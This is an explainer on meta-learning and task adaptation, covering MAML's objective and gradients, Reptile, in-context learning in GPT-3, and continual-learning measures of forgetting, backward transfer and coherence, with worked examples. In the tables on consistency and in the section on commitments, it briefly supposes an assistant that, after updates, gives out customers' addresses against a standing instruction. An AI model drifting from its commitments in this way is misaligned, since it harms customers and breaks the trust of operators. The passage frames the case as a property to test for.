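# Meta-learning and task adaptation: what fast-adapting systems optimise and whether they stay consistent across updates

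## What are meta-learning and task adaptation?

Meta-learning, often called "learning to learn", trains a machine learning system on many tasks so that it can later learn a new one quickly. Ordinary training produces a model for one job, such as telling handwritten digits apart, while meta-learning produces a learner, which is a procedure that takes a few examples from an unfamiliar task and returns a model for it. Son, Lee and Kim (2023) make the same distinction in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*.

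Task adaptation is broader than meta-learning and covers any change in a system's behaviour that fits it to a particular task. Engineers can adapt a neural network by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They can also adapt a language model without changing its weights, by including examples of the task in its input. Either method can quickly improve performance on the task, but the standard tests of meta-learning do not measure what happens when one adaptation follows another.

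### Tasks, losses and gradient steps

In meta-learning, a task is a small, self-contained learning problem. It has a source of data and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the system's outputs are on that data. When the system has to predict a quantity, the usual loss is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) defines tasks broadly enough to cover agents that act over time, so its tasks also include a rule for how the situation changes after each action and a length in steps, which is one for plain prediction.

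A task distribution is the range of tasks that the training tasks are drawn from and how often each kind appears. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrate its role with mazes. An agent trained in a single maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones. Most researchers assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a claim that a system learns quickly nearly always applies only within a certain range of tasks.

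The elementary move in training a network is the gradient step. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L$ is the loss on the current data, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the step.

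Meta-learning splits each task's data into support examples, which the system adapts on, and query examples, which it doesn't see during adaptation. The loss on the query examples measures how well the adapted system performs. Without the split, a system could get a perfect score by memorising the few examples it adapted on.

### Two loops, on sine waves

Finn and colleagues introduced Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) and tried it first on a toy problem. Each task is a sine wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5.0, and its own phase (sideways shift), between 0 and $\pi$. The network receives a position $x$ between −5 and 5 and has to output the height of the wave there. It has two hidden layers of 40 units and sees only a few points of each wave.

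Training runs a fast inner loop inside a slow outer loop. The inner loop starts from weights $\theta$, called the initialisation, and takes a single gradient step of size 0.01 on ten support points from one wave, which gives adapted weights $\theta'$ for that wave. The outer loop measures the loss of $\theta'$ on query points from the same wave. It repeats this process for a batch of other waves, starting each time from the same $\theta$, and then changes $\theta$ a little so that a single step from it will give better results. After many rounds, $\theta$ itself may not fit any wave well, because the outer loop minimises the loss measured after the step. Neighbouring fields use the same terms. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that learn from reward over long periods, describes the inner loop as learning on a fast time scale and the outer loop as the slower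 process of learning about learning.

Given five points from a new sine wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one gradient step, 0.38 after five and 0.35 after ten. Finn and colleagues compared it with a network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves pooled together, which had errors of 2.41, 2.23 and 2.19 after the same numbers of steps on the same five points. The same $x$ has different heights in different tasks, so a network that minimises the pooled error ends up predicting the average height. Averaging the weights of trained networks did not give a good starting point either. Finn and colleagues trained 500 separate networks, each on its own wave to an error below 0.02, and started from the mean of their weights. The best of three variants still had an error of 2.91 after one step.

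Two further results from this experiment look encouraging for stability, but only within a single task. When all the support points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network could still infer the wave in the other half. It also kept improving over ten steps, although training had optimised its performance after only one. Every step used the same few points from the same wave, so the experiment does not show what happens when the network goes on to adapt to a second wave. Finn and colleagues open their paper with the hope of agents that continue to adapt as more data becomes available, which is much broader than this test can confirm.

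### Weights and context as carriers

The methods so far adapt a model by changing its weights, but a model can also adapt through the text it has read. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, and tested it by placing worked examples of a task in its context, the text it takes as input. The context held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. The model's continuation of the text counted as its answer, and no gradient step took place. Brown and colleagues still described this process in terms of the two loops. Pre-training on a huge body of text is the slow outer loop, and the inner loop, which they call "in-context learning", runs while the model processes a single sequence.

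In LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several examples set out as fill-in-the-blank exercises. Brown and colleagues think the several examples let the model infer that exactly one word was wanted, but the format differed between the conditions, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. They left open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or recognises one it met in pre-training. The term "in-context adaptation" covers both possibilities, because it means any change of behaviour that comes from what the model has read while its weights stay fixed.

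GPT-3 acquired this ability as a by-product of predicting text, but other systems are designed to have it. In the memory-based meta-learning that Ortega and colleagues review, the outer loop trains a network with an internal memory on many tasks until the network can learn by changing its memory, in a way that approximates Bayesian inference. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a learning algorithm that emerges inside a network's activity need not resemble the algorithm that trained the network. It may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating, or biases that the training algorithm lacks. Researchers therefore cannot infer the strengths or flaws of in-context adaptation from what they know about gradient descent.

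Three questions help to keep the neighbouring ideas apart: what changes, what the training aimed at, and whether the change stays.

| | What changes | What the training aims at | Does the change stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | Performance on one chosen task | Yes, the changed model is the product |
| Meta-learning | Weights or memory in the inner loop; the starting point or the whole network in the outer loop | Performance on a new task after brief adaptation | The outer loop's changes stay; the inner loop's normally do not |
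| In-context adaptation | Context | In GPT-3's case, predicting text | Only while the examples remain in the context |
| Continual learning | Weights, as a rule | Performance on all tasks met so far | Yes, each update is the starting point of the next |

The rows overlap. MAML's inner loop is fine-tuning on a handful of examples, whereas fine-tuning a language model typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands, according to Brown and colleagues. In-context adaptation may or may not result from deliberate meta-learning. Continual learning differs more from the others because it has a different criterion for success. Split-MNIST, a simple benchmark, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them one after another. The main score is the final model's performance on test examples from all five tasks. A network that trains naively on such a sequence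 overwrites what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

### Origins

The idea of learning to learn is older than the methods that made it common. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He acknowledged that the computers of the day were too weak for the more ambitious part of the plan. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, gave a concrete method for part of this idea. They treated the rule by which a connection in a neural network changes as a function with its own parameters, and proposed finding them by gradient descent or by genetic algorithms, which select among many candidate solutions.

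*Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, which Thrun wrote in the mid-1990s, came closer to the question of accumulating experience by considering a learner that faces a stream of tasks over its lifetime. The test task was to tell a shoe from sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Methods that could also draw on 100 images of each of five other objects mostly classified about 75% of the test images correctly, though one managed only 62.1%. Methods without those extra images got about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With 20 training images, the advantage shrank to a few points for the best methods (90.8% against 88.4%). Thrun called the images of the other objects "support sets", a term that now has a different meaning. He scored only the newest task, so the experiment did not check whether the system could still recognise earlier objects such as the bottle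 or the hat.

MAML, which adapts a model by updating its weights, followed in 2017, and GPT-3, which adapts to a task using information in its context, followed in 2020. Most later work builds on these two kinds of adaptation.

### Reset and carried-over updates

In Son and colleagues' algorithm for standard meta-learning, the learner creates the model afresh for every new task, adapts it on the support examples, scores it on the query examples and then discards it. Testing works the same way, and the result is the average of the scores. MAML follows this pattern by returning to $\theta$ before each wave. Brown and colleagues did something equivalent with context by drawing a random set of examples for each test item, so that each item had its own prompt. A reset means discarding an adaptation and going back to the initialisation or to an empty context.

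There is a good reason for resets. A few-shot benchmark exists to measure how well a system learns, and leftovers from earlier tasks would muddy the measurement. The cost shows up in symbols. Write $U(\theta, D)$ for the weights that result when a system starts at $\theta$ and adapts to data $D$. With resets, two tasks give

$$U(\theta, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad U(\theta, D_2),$$

and the data of task 1 have no influence on the result for task 2. An evaluator could run the tasks in any order and get the same average. When updates carry over, the system instead goes through

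$$\theta_1 = U(\theta_0, D_1), \qquad \theta_2 = U(\theta_1, D_2).$$

Now task 2 begins from $\theta_1$, which the outer loop never tuned as a starting point, and we can also test how well $\theta_2$ still does on task 1. Average scores from tests that reset the system before each task don't show how well it adapts from $\theta_1$ or how much of task 1 it retains, so two systems with identical few-shot results could behave very differently after fifty updates. Son and colleagues expect plain MAML to struggle in this setting because it leaves all the weights open to change, which may make the network too plastic to retain earlier tasks.

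Many systems used outside the laboratory have no natural point for a reset. Thrun's examples were service robots that improve over their entire lifetime and personal software assistants that do various jobs for various users. An assistant carries its updates over if it starts each day from yesterday's weights or keeps earlier exchanges in its context. This can help with later tasks, at least on simple numerical problems. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 received several regression problems in succession within one context and had a lower error on the last problem than on the first, apparently because the earlier problems had shifted its prior expectations towards the statistics of the environment they came from. To find out whether the model still handled the first problem well, one would have to return to it at the end.

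Retesting on an earlier task is not always fair, though. Suppose the sine-wave network adapts to one wave, keeps the new weights, and then adapts to another. The two waves have different heights at most positions, and the network's only input is the position, so no set of weights can fit both. The network has to lose the old wave to fit the new one. If it also received a label identifying the wave, it could in principle fit both, and losing the old one would count as a failure.

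## What does it mean to stay consistent across updates?

Researchers use the word "consistent" for at least four properties of a learner, and a system can have one without another. In statistics, an adaptation procedure is consistent if it reaches a good solution to a task once it has enough data from that task. Researchers in continual learning focus more on retention, meaning that a system still performs well on earlier tasks after later updates. Successive predictions are coherent if they fit together as the probabilities of a single reasoner who revises them only in response to evidence. Finally, a system's commitments are stable if later updates don't change the goals, instructions, values or refusal rules that should stay fixed.

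The invented cases below show how the four come apart.

| What holds | What fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical consistency | Retention | A sine-wave network receives a label for each wave and trains on thousands of points from one wave after another. It fits each new wave and overwrites the one before. |
| Retention | Statistical consistency | An engineer freezes a network's weights. It keeps every old skill and cannot learn the next task. |
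| Coherence | Statistical consistency | A Bayesian considers only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and one 80%. The real coin is fair, so the prediction never settles at 50%. |
| Retention | Coherence | A classifier still labels every old image correctly, but its confidence climbs from 60% to 99% as it trains on labels drawn from its own predictions. |
| Coherence | Stability of commitments | An assistant's forecasts follow the rules of probability exactly. After an update it gives out customers' addresses, against a standing instruction. |
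| Stability of commitments | Retention | A filter outside the model blocks every message that contains an address. The model behind the filter loses its ability to schedule meetings. |

Statistical consistency is the sense closest to the usual aim of meta-learning. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as a theoretical property that ensures, under certain assumptions, that an algorithm can adapt to any task at test time. They tested reinforcement learning agents on tasks from outside the training distribution. Consistent algorithms could usually adapt and inconsistent ones could not, although some consistent algorithms still failed for reasons such as poor exploration. When the researchers kept updating every component of the agent on the new task, the inconsistent algorithms adapted as well as the consistent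 ones or better. But changing every component, as plain MAML does, puts retention at risk.

### Measuring retention

Let $a_{k,j}$ be a system's accuracy on test examples from task $j$ after it has trained on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of task $j$ as the gap between the best accuracy the system ever had on it and the accuracy it has now, and then average over all the earlier tasks:

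$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_j^k$$

The other common measure is backward transfer. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) describes it as the influence that learning one task has on performance on a previous one. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) writes out the formula, which for $T$ tasks is

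$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right).$$

Here the baseline is the accuracy right after the system learned the task, and a negative value means a loss of accuracy. Some papers reverse the sign. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, reports the same quantity as "negative backward transfer", where lower values are better.

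Forgetting and backward transfer can give different results. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the system learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks follow. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer for this task is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer forgetting because backward transfer doesn't show that task 2 helped with task 1 before later training did damage. Backward transfer is still the right measure of the net effect of all training after task 1.

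The score also depends on whether the system receives the task's identity at test time. On Split-MNIST, a network with this information only has to choose between two digits, while a network without it has to choose among all ten. Chaudhry and colleagues consider the second test much harder and more realistic.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a method which holds back learning on the current task may have high backward transfer but low final accuracy. Suppose one network reaches 0.55 on a task and stays there, while another reaches 0.95 and drops to 0.85. The first has better backward transfer, but the second is still more accurate. *Dark Experience* therefore relies on average accuracy over all tasks for its main results, though that measure doesn't distinguish a system that forgot a task from one that never learned it.

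### Stability against plasticity

Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with a measure of the opposite fault. They call it intransigence, the inability to learn a new task:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

where $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model that trained on the data of all $k$ tasks together. If a method strongly protects the old tasks, forgetting falls and intransigence tends to rise, and with weak protection the reverse happens. This is the trade-off between stability (keeping what the system has learned) and plasticity (the capacity to learn more).

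The evidence doesn't establish that the trade-off between forgetting and intransigence always holds. Chaudhry and colleagues say the two usually move strongly in opposite directions, but they take this as a sign that the network has run out of capacity or that the method uses its capacity badly. In their experiments, storing a few examples from earlier tasks reduced intransigence significantly. *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) argues that forgetting less helps a system learn later tasks, a result that held on three image benchmarks when the experimenters changed the network architecture. Presumably this works when the tasks have something in common, so that what the network keeps from old tasks is useful in new ones.

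### Immediate loss and the cost of relearning

The standard measures of forgetting and backward transfer both use accuracy at one moment, without giving the system a chance to recover. A system that has lost a skill by this standard may still hold most of what it needs to get the skill back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this distinction to psychology, which separates stored information from accessible information, and lists parallels in neural networks. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can often solve old tasks that the network's outputs no longer solve. Language models can regain lost abilities after a different prompt or a few old examples.

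The natural measure of this is relearning speed, or how many examples or training steps a system needs to return to a given accuracy, compared with a system learning the material from scratch. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies this kind of test to machine unlearning, in which engineers deliberately remove information from a model. The experimenters showed each model five of the erased examples again. Models treated with two of the unlearning methods, SSD and POUR-D, returned to 90% accuracy on the erased material earlier than the retrained comparison models, with no overlap in the ranges of recovery times. A third method, SCRUB, also allowed recovery within 4 to 5 passes through the data, but that model had 0% accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, a failure that recovery speed alone would not have revealed. These results show that output accuracy can miss stored information,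 but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary continual learning, because deliberate erasure may differ from accidental forgetting.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests that a model forgets through two processes. It quickly loses some access to all the old facts at once, by an amount that depends on what the new data have in common, while each individual fact erodes more slowly. The shift that hides the old facts also helps the model with new ones, so further training never reverses it. If this is right, the features that let a model learn new facts quickly may also make old ones harder to recover, and a system built for fast adaptation would need testing on both learning and recovery.

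### Coherence and the order of evidence

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a clinical trial to introduce coherence. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The trial's design guarantees that the order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast should not depend on which missing patient the model fills in first.

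The formal name for such data is exchangeable. A sequence $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same under every reordering $\sigma$:

$$p(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = p(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every } n$$

De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to Bayesian inference. An infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips has the same probabilities as repeated flips of a single coin whose heads rate $\theta$ was first drawn at random. Predicting such a sequence therefore means learning about $\theta$, whether or not the learner represents $\theta$ explicitly.

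The martingale property is a weaker condition. For every $k \geq 1$ it requires

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}),$$

where $Z_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations. In the trial, the company could ask for a forecast about a patient straight away. Or it could first have the model invent results for other missing patients, add them to the data, ask for the forecast then, and average over many such inventions. The two answers should agree, because invented patients contain no information that the model didn't already have. Falck and colleagues, who use this condition to test language models, call a violation an "introspective hallucination".

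Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, but not every sequence with the martingale property is exchangeable, as two ways of predicting coin flips show. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every heads rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. A running average starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

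| Flips so far | Bayesian | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Tails | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Both pass the one-step martingale check on the mean. If the running average stands at $p$, it expects heads with probability $p$, so its expected next value is

$$p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + (1-p)\,\tfrac{1}{2}p = p.$$

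The same calculation works for the Bayesian. But the running average gives different predictions when the same two results come in a different order, so passing the check does not guarantee that order doesn't matter. Order also affects the probabilities of whole sequences. The running average gives tails-heads-heads a probability of 0.078 and heads-tails-heads 0.047, while the Bayesian gives both 1/12.

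This running average is a case of exponential smoothing. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, use exponential smoothing as an example of predictions that have the martingale property but are not exchangeable. They consider it reasonable for a forecaster who thinks older observations should count for less. The running average has an advantage if someone might swap the coin partway through. Exchangeability is an assumption about the data, so depending on order is a defect in a learner only when order is irrelevant.

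According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), martingale predictions make a sequence asymptotically exchangeable, which means that it behaves more and more like an exchangeable one as it goes on. This helps little with the running average. If the flips are drawn from its own predictions, it eventually settles on all heads or all tails, and order stops mattering only at that point.

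Checking only the mean also leaves much of a forecast untested. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, consider components that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failure rate is known to be 10%, the probability that four given components all fail is 0.0001. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the mean is the same but the probability is about 0.00065, more than six times as high. Two learners could therefore assign the same probability to any single next observation and still differ this much on the probability of four failures in a row.

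### Forgetting as a failure of self-consistency

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting in terms of coherence. They object that accuracy-based measures mix the loss of old information with the benefits of new learning. They propose instead training a learner on data that contain nothing new to it and checking whether its predictions drift.

The test begins with the learner's current state $Z$ and its predictive distribution over future data, $q(H \mid Z)$. The learner makes predictions, the experimenter samples outcomes from them, and the learner trains on those outcomes with its normal update rule as if they were real. This is the simulated update. After $k$ such steps the learner has a new predictive distribution, and averaging over all the ways the samples could have turned out gives $q_k^*(H \mid Z)$. A learner is $k$-step self-consistent if

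$$q(H \mid Z) = q_k^*(H \mid Z).$$

When the two sides differ, the gap is the learner's propensity to forget,

$$\Gamma_k = D\big(q(H \mid Z)\,\|\,q_k^*(H \mid Z)\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Sanati and colleagues estimate it by making copies of a network (1,000 in their listed settings), training each on 40 steps of its own sampled outputs, and comparing the average of the copies' predictions with the original's. The inputs come from held-out data.

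They prove that a learner which updates by exact Bayesian inference has $\Gamma_k = 0$ for every $k$. The core of the argument is a cancellation. Let $q(\theta)$ be the learner's current belief about the parameter $\theta$. It samples an outcome $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and Bayes' rule then changes the belief to $q(x\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)/q(x)$. Averaged over outcomes, the belief is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{q(x \mid \theta)\,q(\theta)}{q(x)} = q(\theta)\sum_x q(x \mid \theta) = q(\theta),$$

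which is where it started. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The probability of each observation, averaged over $\theta$, exists and is finite.
- The learner applies Bayes' rule exactly.
- Once the current state is given, earlier states make no further difference to its predictions.
- The forecast of the future is a mixture of the forecasts for each $\theta$, weighted by current belief.
- The functions are regular enough to allow a change in the order of integration.

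None of the listed assumptions requires the model to be correct, so the Bayesian who considers only two kinds of coin also scores zero. Approximate Bayesian methods violate the second assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The fourth assumption matters more than it may seem to, as the coin shows. Before any flips, the Bayesian with the uniform prior gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3. One simulated flip changes this to 1/2 or 1/6, and the average is still 1/3. The running average stores only one number, so suppose it forecasts independent flips at 0.5 and gives two heads a probability of 1/4. One simulated flip changes this to 9/16 or 1/16, with an average of 5/16, so it fails the condition on the whole distribution although it passed the check on the mean. But a Bayesian who forecast the two flips as independent, each at the current mean, would also fail, moving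 from 1/4 to 5/18. If the test compares only forecasts of a single flip, the running average passes again, so the score depends on how much of the predicted future the test covers.

Sanati and colleagues found a nonzero propensity to forget in every kind of neural network training they tried, including training on a single unchanging task. In a small network learning to classify points in two dimensions, this propensity rose abruptly when new classes arrived partway through training. An agent that learned from reward forgot most erratically when it could replay only its latest experiences.

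Surprisingly, Sanati and colleagues found that the fastest training did not coincide with the least forgetting. On a sine-wave regression task with 40 data points, forgetting increased with momentum, a setting that makes each weight update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, but the loss fell fastest at a fairly high momentum of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, convolutional and residual networks forgot much more than simpler models but classified the images best. They conclude that moderate forgetting helps an approximate learner adapt, because the learner has to discard some information to make room for new information.

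The experiments support a correlation more than they support that explanation. Momentum and architecture affect training in many ways, and no experiment changed forgetting while holding everything else fixed. One result goes against the correlation, since larger batches of data both reduced forgetting and sped up training. Most of the experiments also used tiny networks. Minimising $\Gamma_k$ seems to be a poor goal by itself, but the results don't justify tolerating the loss of an earlier task, which is a different quantity.

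### Why consistency is not sameness

A coherent learner can change its predictions a great deal. After ten heads in a row, the Bayesian with the uniform prior has raised its probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.92, and a tail then lowers it to 0.85. Neither change violates the martingale property, which requires only that the learner's current prediction equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it considers each outcome. Coherence rules out changes that the learner could have predicted, because a learner that expects its estimate to be higher tomorrow already has a reason to raise it today. Sanati and colleagues discuss a similar run of ten heads followed by a tail, and conclude that a learner's surprise does not mean it has forgotten anything.

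For the same reason, a score of zero does not show that a learner is competent. Under this definition, a learner that never updates does not forget, and neither does a classifier that reverses all its predictions at every step, because its state already implies those reversals. Yet the classifier's accuracy on old tasks would collapse at every other step. Retention therefore needs a separate test that uses real examples from the earlier tasks.

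Commitments need their own standard, because evidence that should change a prediction often should not change a commitment. Suppose an assistant is instructed to keep customers' addresses private, and over many conversations it learns that most people who ask for an address have a harmless reason. A coherent learner should lower its estimate of the risk, but the instruction stands until someone with the authority to withdraw it does so. The rules of probability don't determine whether the assistant will keep following it. A tester would have to record the commitment before the updates begin, repeat the same requests after each update, and count the violations, excluding any that result from changes the operator authorised.

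## What does MAML optimise?

MAML optimises a network's average loss across many tasks, measured after the network has taken one or more gradient steps on each task from the same starting weights. The average does not include the loss before those steps. MAML therefore finds different starting weights than training on all the tasks at once would, and the difference can be large even with two tasks and a single weight.

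The two loops work as they did on the sine waves. Write $S_i$ for the support examples of task $i$ and $Q_i$ for its query examples. The inner loop takes a step of size $\alpha$ on the support loss, from $\theta$ to the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop then moves $\theta$ by a step of size $\beta$ against the gradient of the summed query losses. In the notation of Finn and colleagues, slightly simplified, the objective is

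$$\min_\theta F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i') = \sum_i L_{Q_i}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)\big).$$

The usual alternative is joint training, which minimises $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, with no step inside the brackets.

### The outer gradient

The outer loop needs the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\theta$, although the losses depend on $\theta$ only through the adapted weights. By the chain rule,

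$$\nabla F(\theta) = \sum_i \big(I - \alpha H_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_{Q_i}(\theta_i'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_i$ is the Hessian of the support loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The last factor is an ordinary gradient, taken at the adapted weights. The bracket is there because moving $\theta$ also changes the step that starts from it. Where the support loss curves sharply, a small shift in $\theta$ alters the support gradient, and the step lands somewhere else.

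With $k$ inner steps, the bracket becomes a product of $k$ such brackets, one per step. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) point out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that this makes MAML a poor match for problems that need many steps at test time.

### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose the model has one weight, $\theta$, and each task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta - c)^2$, where $c$ is the best value of $\theta$ for the task and $a$ is the steepness of the loss around it. The first task has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the second has $a = 1.8$ and $c = 1$. The inner step size is 0.5.

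Joint training sets the sum of the two gradients to zero:

$$\theta + 1.8(\theta - 1) = 0, \qquad \theta = \frac{1.8}{2.8} \approx 0.643.$$

For MAML we need to know where a step leads. The gradient is $a(\theta - c)$, so one step gives

$$\theta' - c = (1 - \alpha a)(\theta - c).$$

A step on the first task halves the distance to its solution, while a step on the second leaves only a tenth. The sum of the losses after the step is therefore

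$$F(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)^2\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.8)(0.1)^2(\theta-1)^2 = 0.125\,\theta^2 + 0.009\,(\theta - 1)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $\theta = 0.018/0.268 \approx 0.067$. MAML settles almost on top of the first task's solution, because one step nearly solves the steeper task from anywhere.

| Starting point | Loss before the step (task 1, task 2) | Total before | Loss after the step (task 1, task 2) | Total after |
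|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 0.643 | 0.207, 0.115 | 0.321 | 0.0517, 0.0011 | 0.0528 |
| MAML, 0.067 | 0.002, 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.0006, 0.0078 | 0.0084 |

Before the step, the total loss from the MAML starting point is more than twice that from the joint one. After the step, it is about a sixth of the loss from the joint one. The MAML objective counts only the loss after the step, so a model is not penalised for being very bad at a task before adapting to it.

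Joint training and MAML both give a weighted average of the two solutions. Joint training weights each solution by $a$, and MAML weights it by $a(1-\alpha a)^2$. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derive the same weights for linear regression when each task has plenty of data. The MAML answer depends heavily on the step size, so an initialisation that is ideal for one step size can be poor for another. With a step of 0.1, the answer is 0.599, close to joint training. With a step of 1, it is exactly 1, because that step solves the first task completely and only the second still matters.

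Finn and colleagues similarly describe their aim as finding "model parameters that are sensitive to changes in the task", so that a small weight change in the direction of a task's gradient brings a large improvement. In the example, the second task's gradient is 2.6 times as large at the MAML starting point as at the joint starting point.

In a model with a single weight, the starting point determines both the model's current outputs and how a gradient step will change them. A network has many weights, so two initialisations can produce the same outputs but change very differently after a step. Nichol and colleagues show this with a variant of the sine-wave problem in which the phases cover the full circle. The waves average to zero at every input, so joint training can do no better than output zero. A network trained with MAML also outputs roughly zero before it adapts, but its internal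 features let it fit a new wave closely from ten points in 32 gradient steps.

### First-order MAML and Reptile

The Hessian adds a lot of computation to MAML, and Finn and colleagues also tried leaving it out. First-order MAML replaces the bracket $(I - \alpha H_i)$ with $I$, so the outer loop uses the gradient at the adapted weights as if it were the gradient at $\theta$. On MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs, accuracy with one example per class hardly changed (48.07%, against 48.70% for full MAML), and the computation ran about 33% faster. In the two-task example, first-order MAML settles at 0.265 and has a total loss of 0.0136 after the step. It achieves about 88% of full MAML's improvement over joint training.

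Finn and colleagues offer an explanation. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such networks are almost linear locally, so the second derivatives may be close to zero. This can't be the full explanation, because if all the second derivatives were zero, the gradient after a step would be the same as before it, and first-order MAML would be the same as joint training.

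Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. The learner takes $k$ ordinary gradient steps on one task, arrives at $\tilde\theta$, and moves the initialisation part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

Reptile needs no second derivatives and no separate query examples. It is the same as joint training only when it takes $k = 1$ step. We can see why by expanding the updates in powers of the step size.

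Take two batches of data from the same task. Let $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ be their gradients at the initialisation and $\bar H_1$ and $\bar H_2$ their Hessians there. The learner steps along $\bar g_1$ and then computes the gradient of the second batch at the new point. By Taylor's theorem this is

$$g_2 = \bar g_2 - \alpha \bar H_2 \bar g_1 + O(\alpha^2).$$

First-order MAML uses $g_2$ as its outer gradient, Reptile uses $\bar g_1 + g_2$, and full MAML uses $(I - \alpha \bar H_1) g_2$. Up to terms of order $\alpha^2$, the three are

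$$\begin{aligned}
g_{\text{MAML}} &= \bar g_2 - \alpha \bar H_2 \bar g_1 - \alpha \bar H_1 \bar g_2, \\
g_{\text{first-order}} &= \bar g_2 - \alpha \bar H_2 \bar g_1, \\
g_{\text{Reptile}} &= \bar g_1 + \bar g_2 - \alpha \bar H_2 \bar g_1.
\end{aligned}$$

The terms without a Hessian pull towards the joint-training solution. To interpret the others, note that

$$\nabla_\theta(\bar g_1 \cdot \bar g_2) = \bar H_1 \bar g_2 + \bar H_2 \bar g_1.$$

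The two batches are interchangeable, so $\bar H_1 \bar g_2$ and $\bar H_2 \bar g_1$ have the same average, which is half the gradient of the inner product $\bar g_1 \cdot \bar g_2$. These products have a minus sign in the quantities that the outer loop descends, so all three methods move $\theta$ towards larger values of the inner product. When the inner product is positive, a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, which is generalisation within a task. The strength of this effect depends on the weight of the inner-product term relative to the joint-training term, which is $2\alpha$ in MAML, $\alpha$ in first-order MAML and $\alpha/2$ in Reptile. With $k$ batches, each weight is multiplied by $k - 1$.

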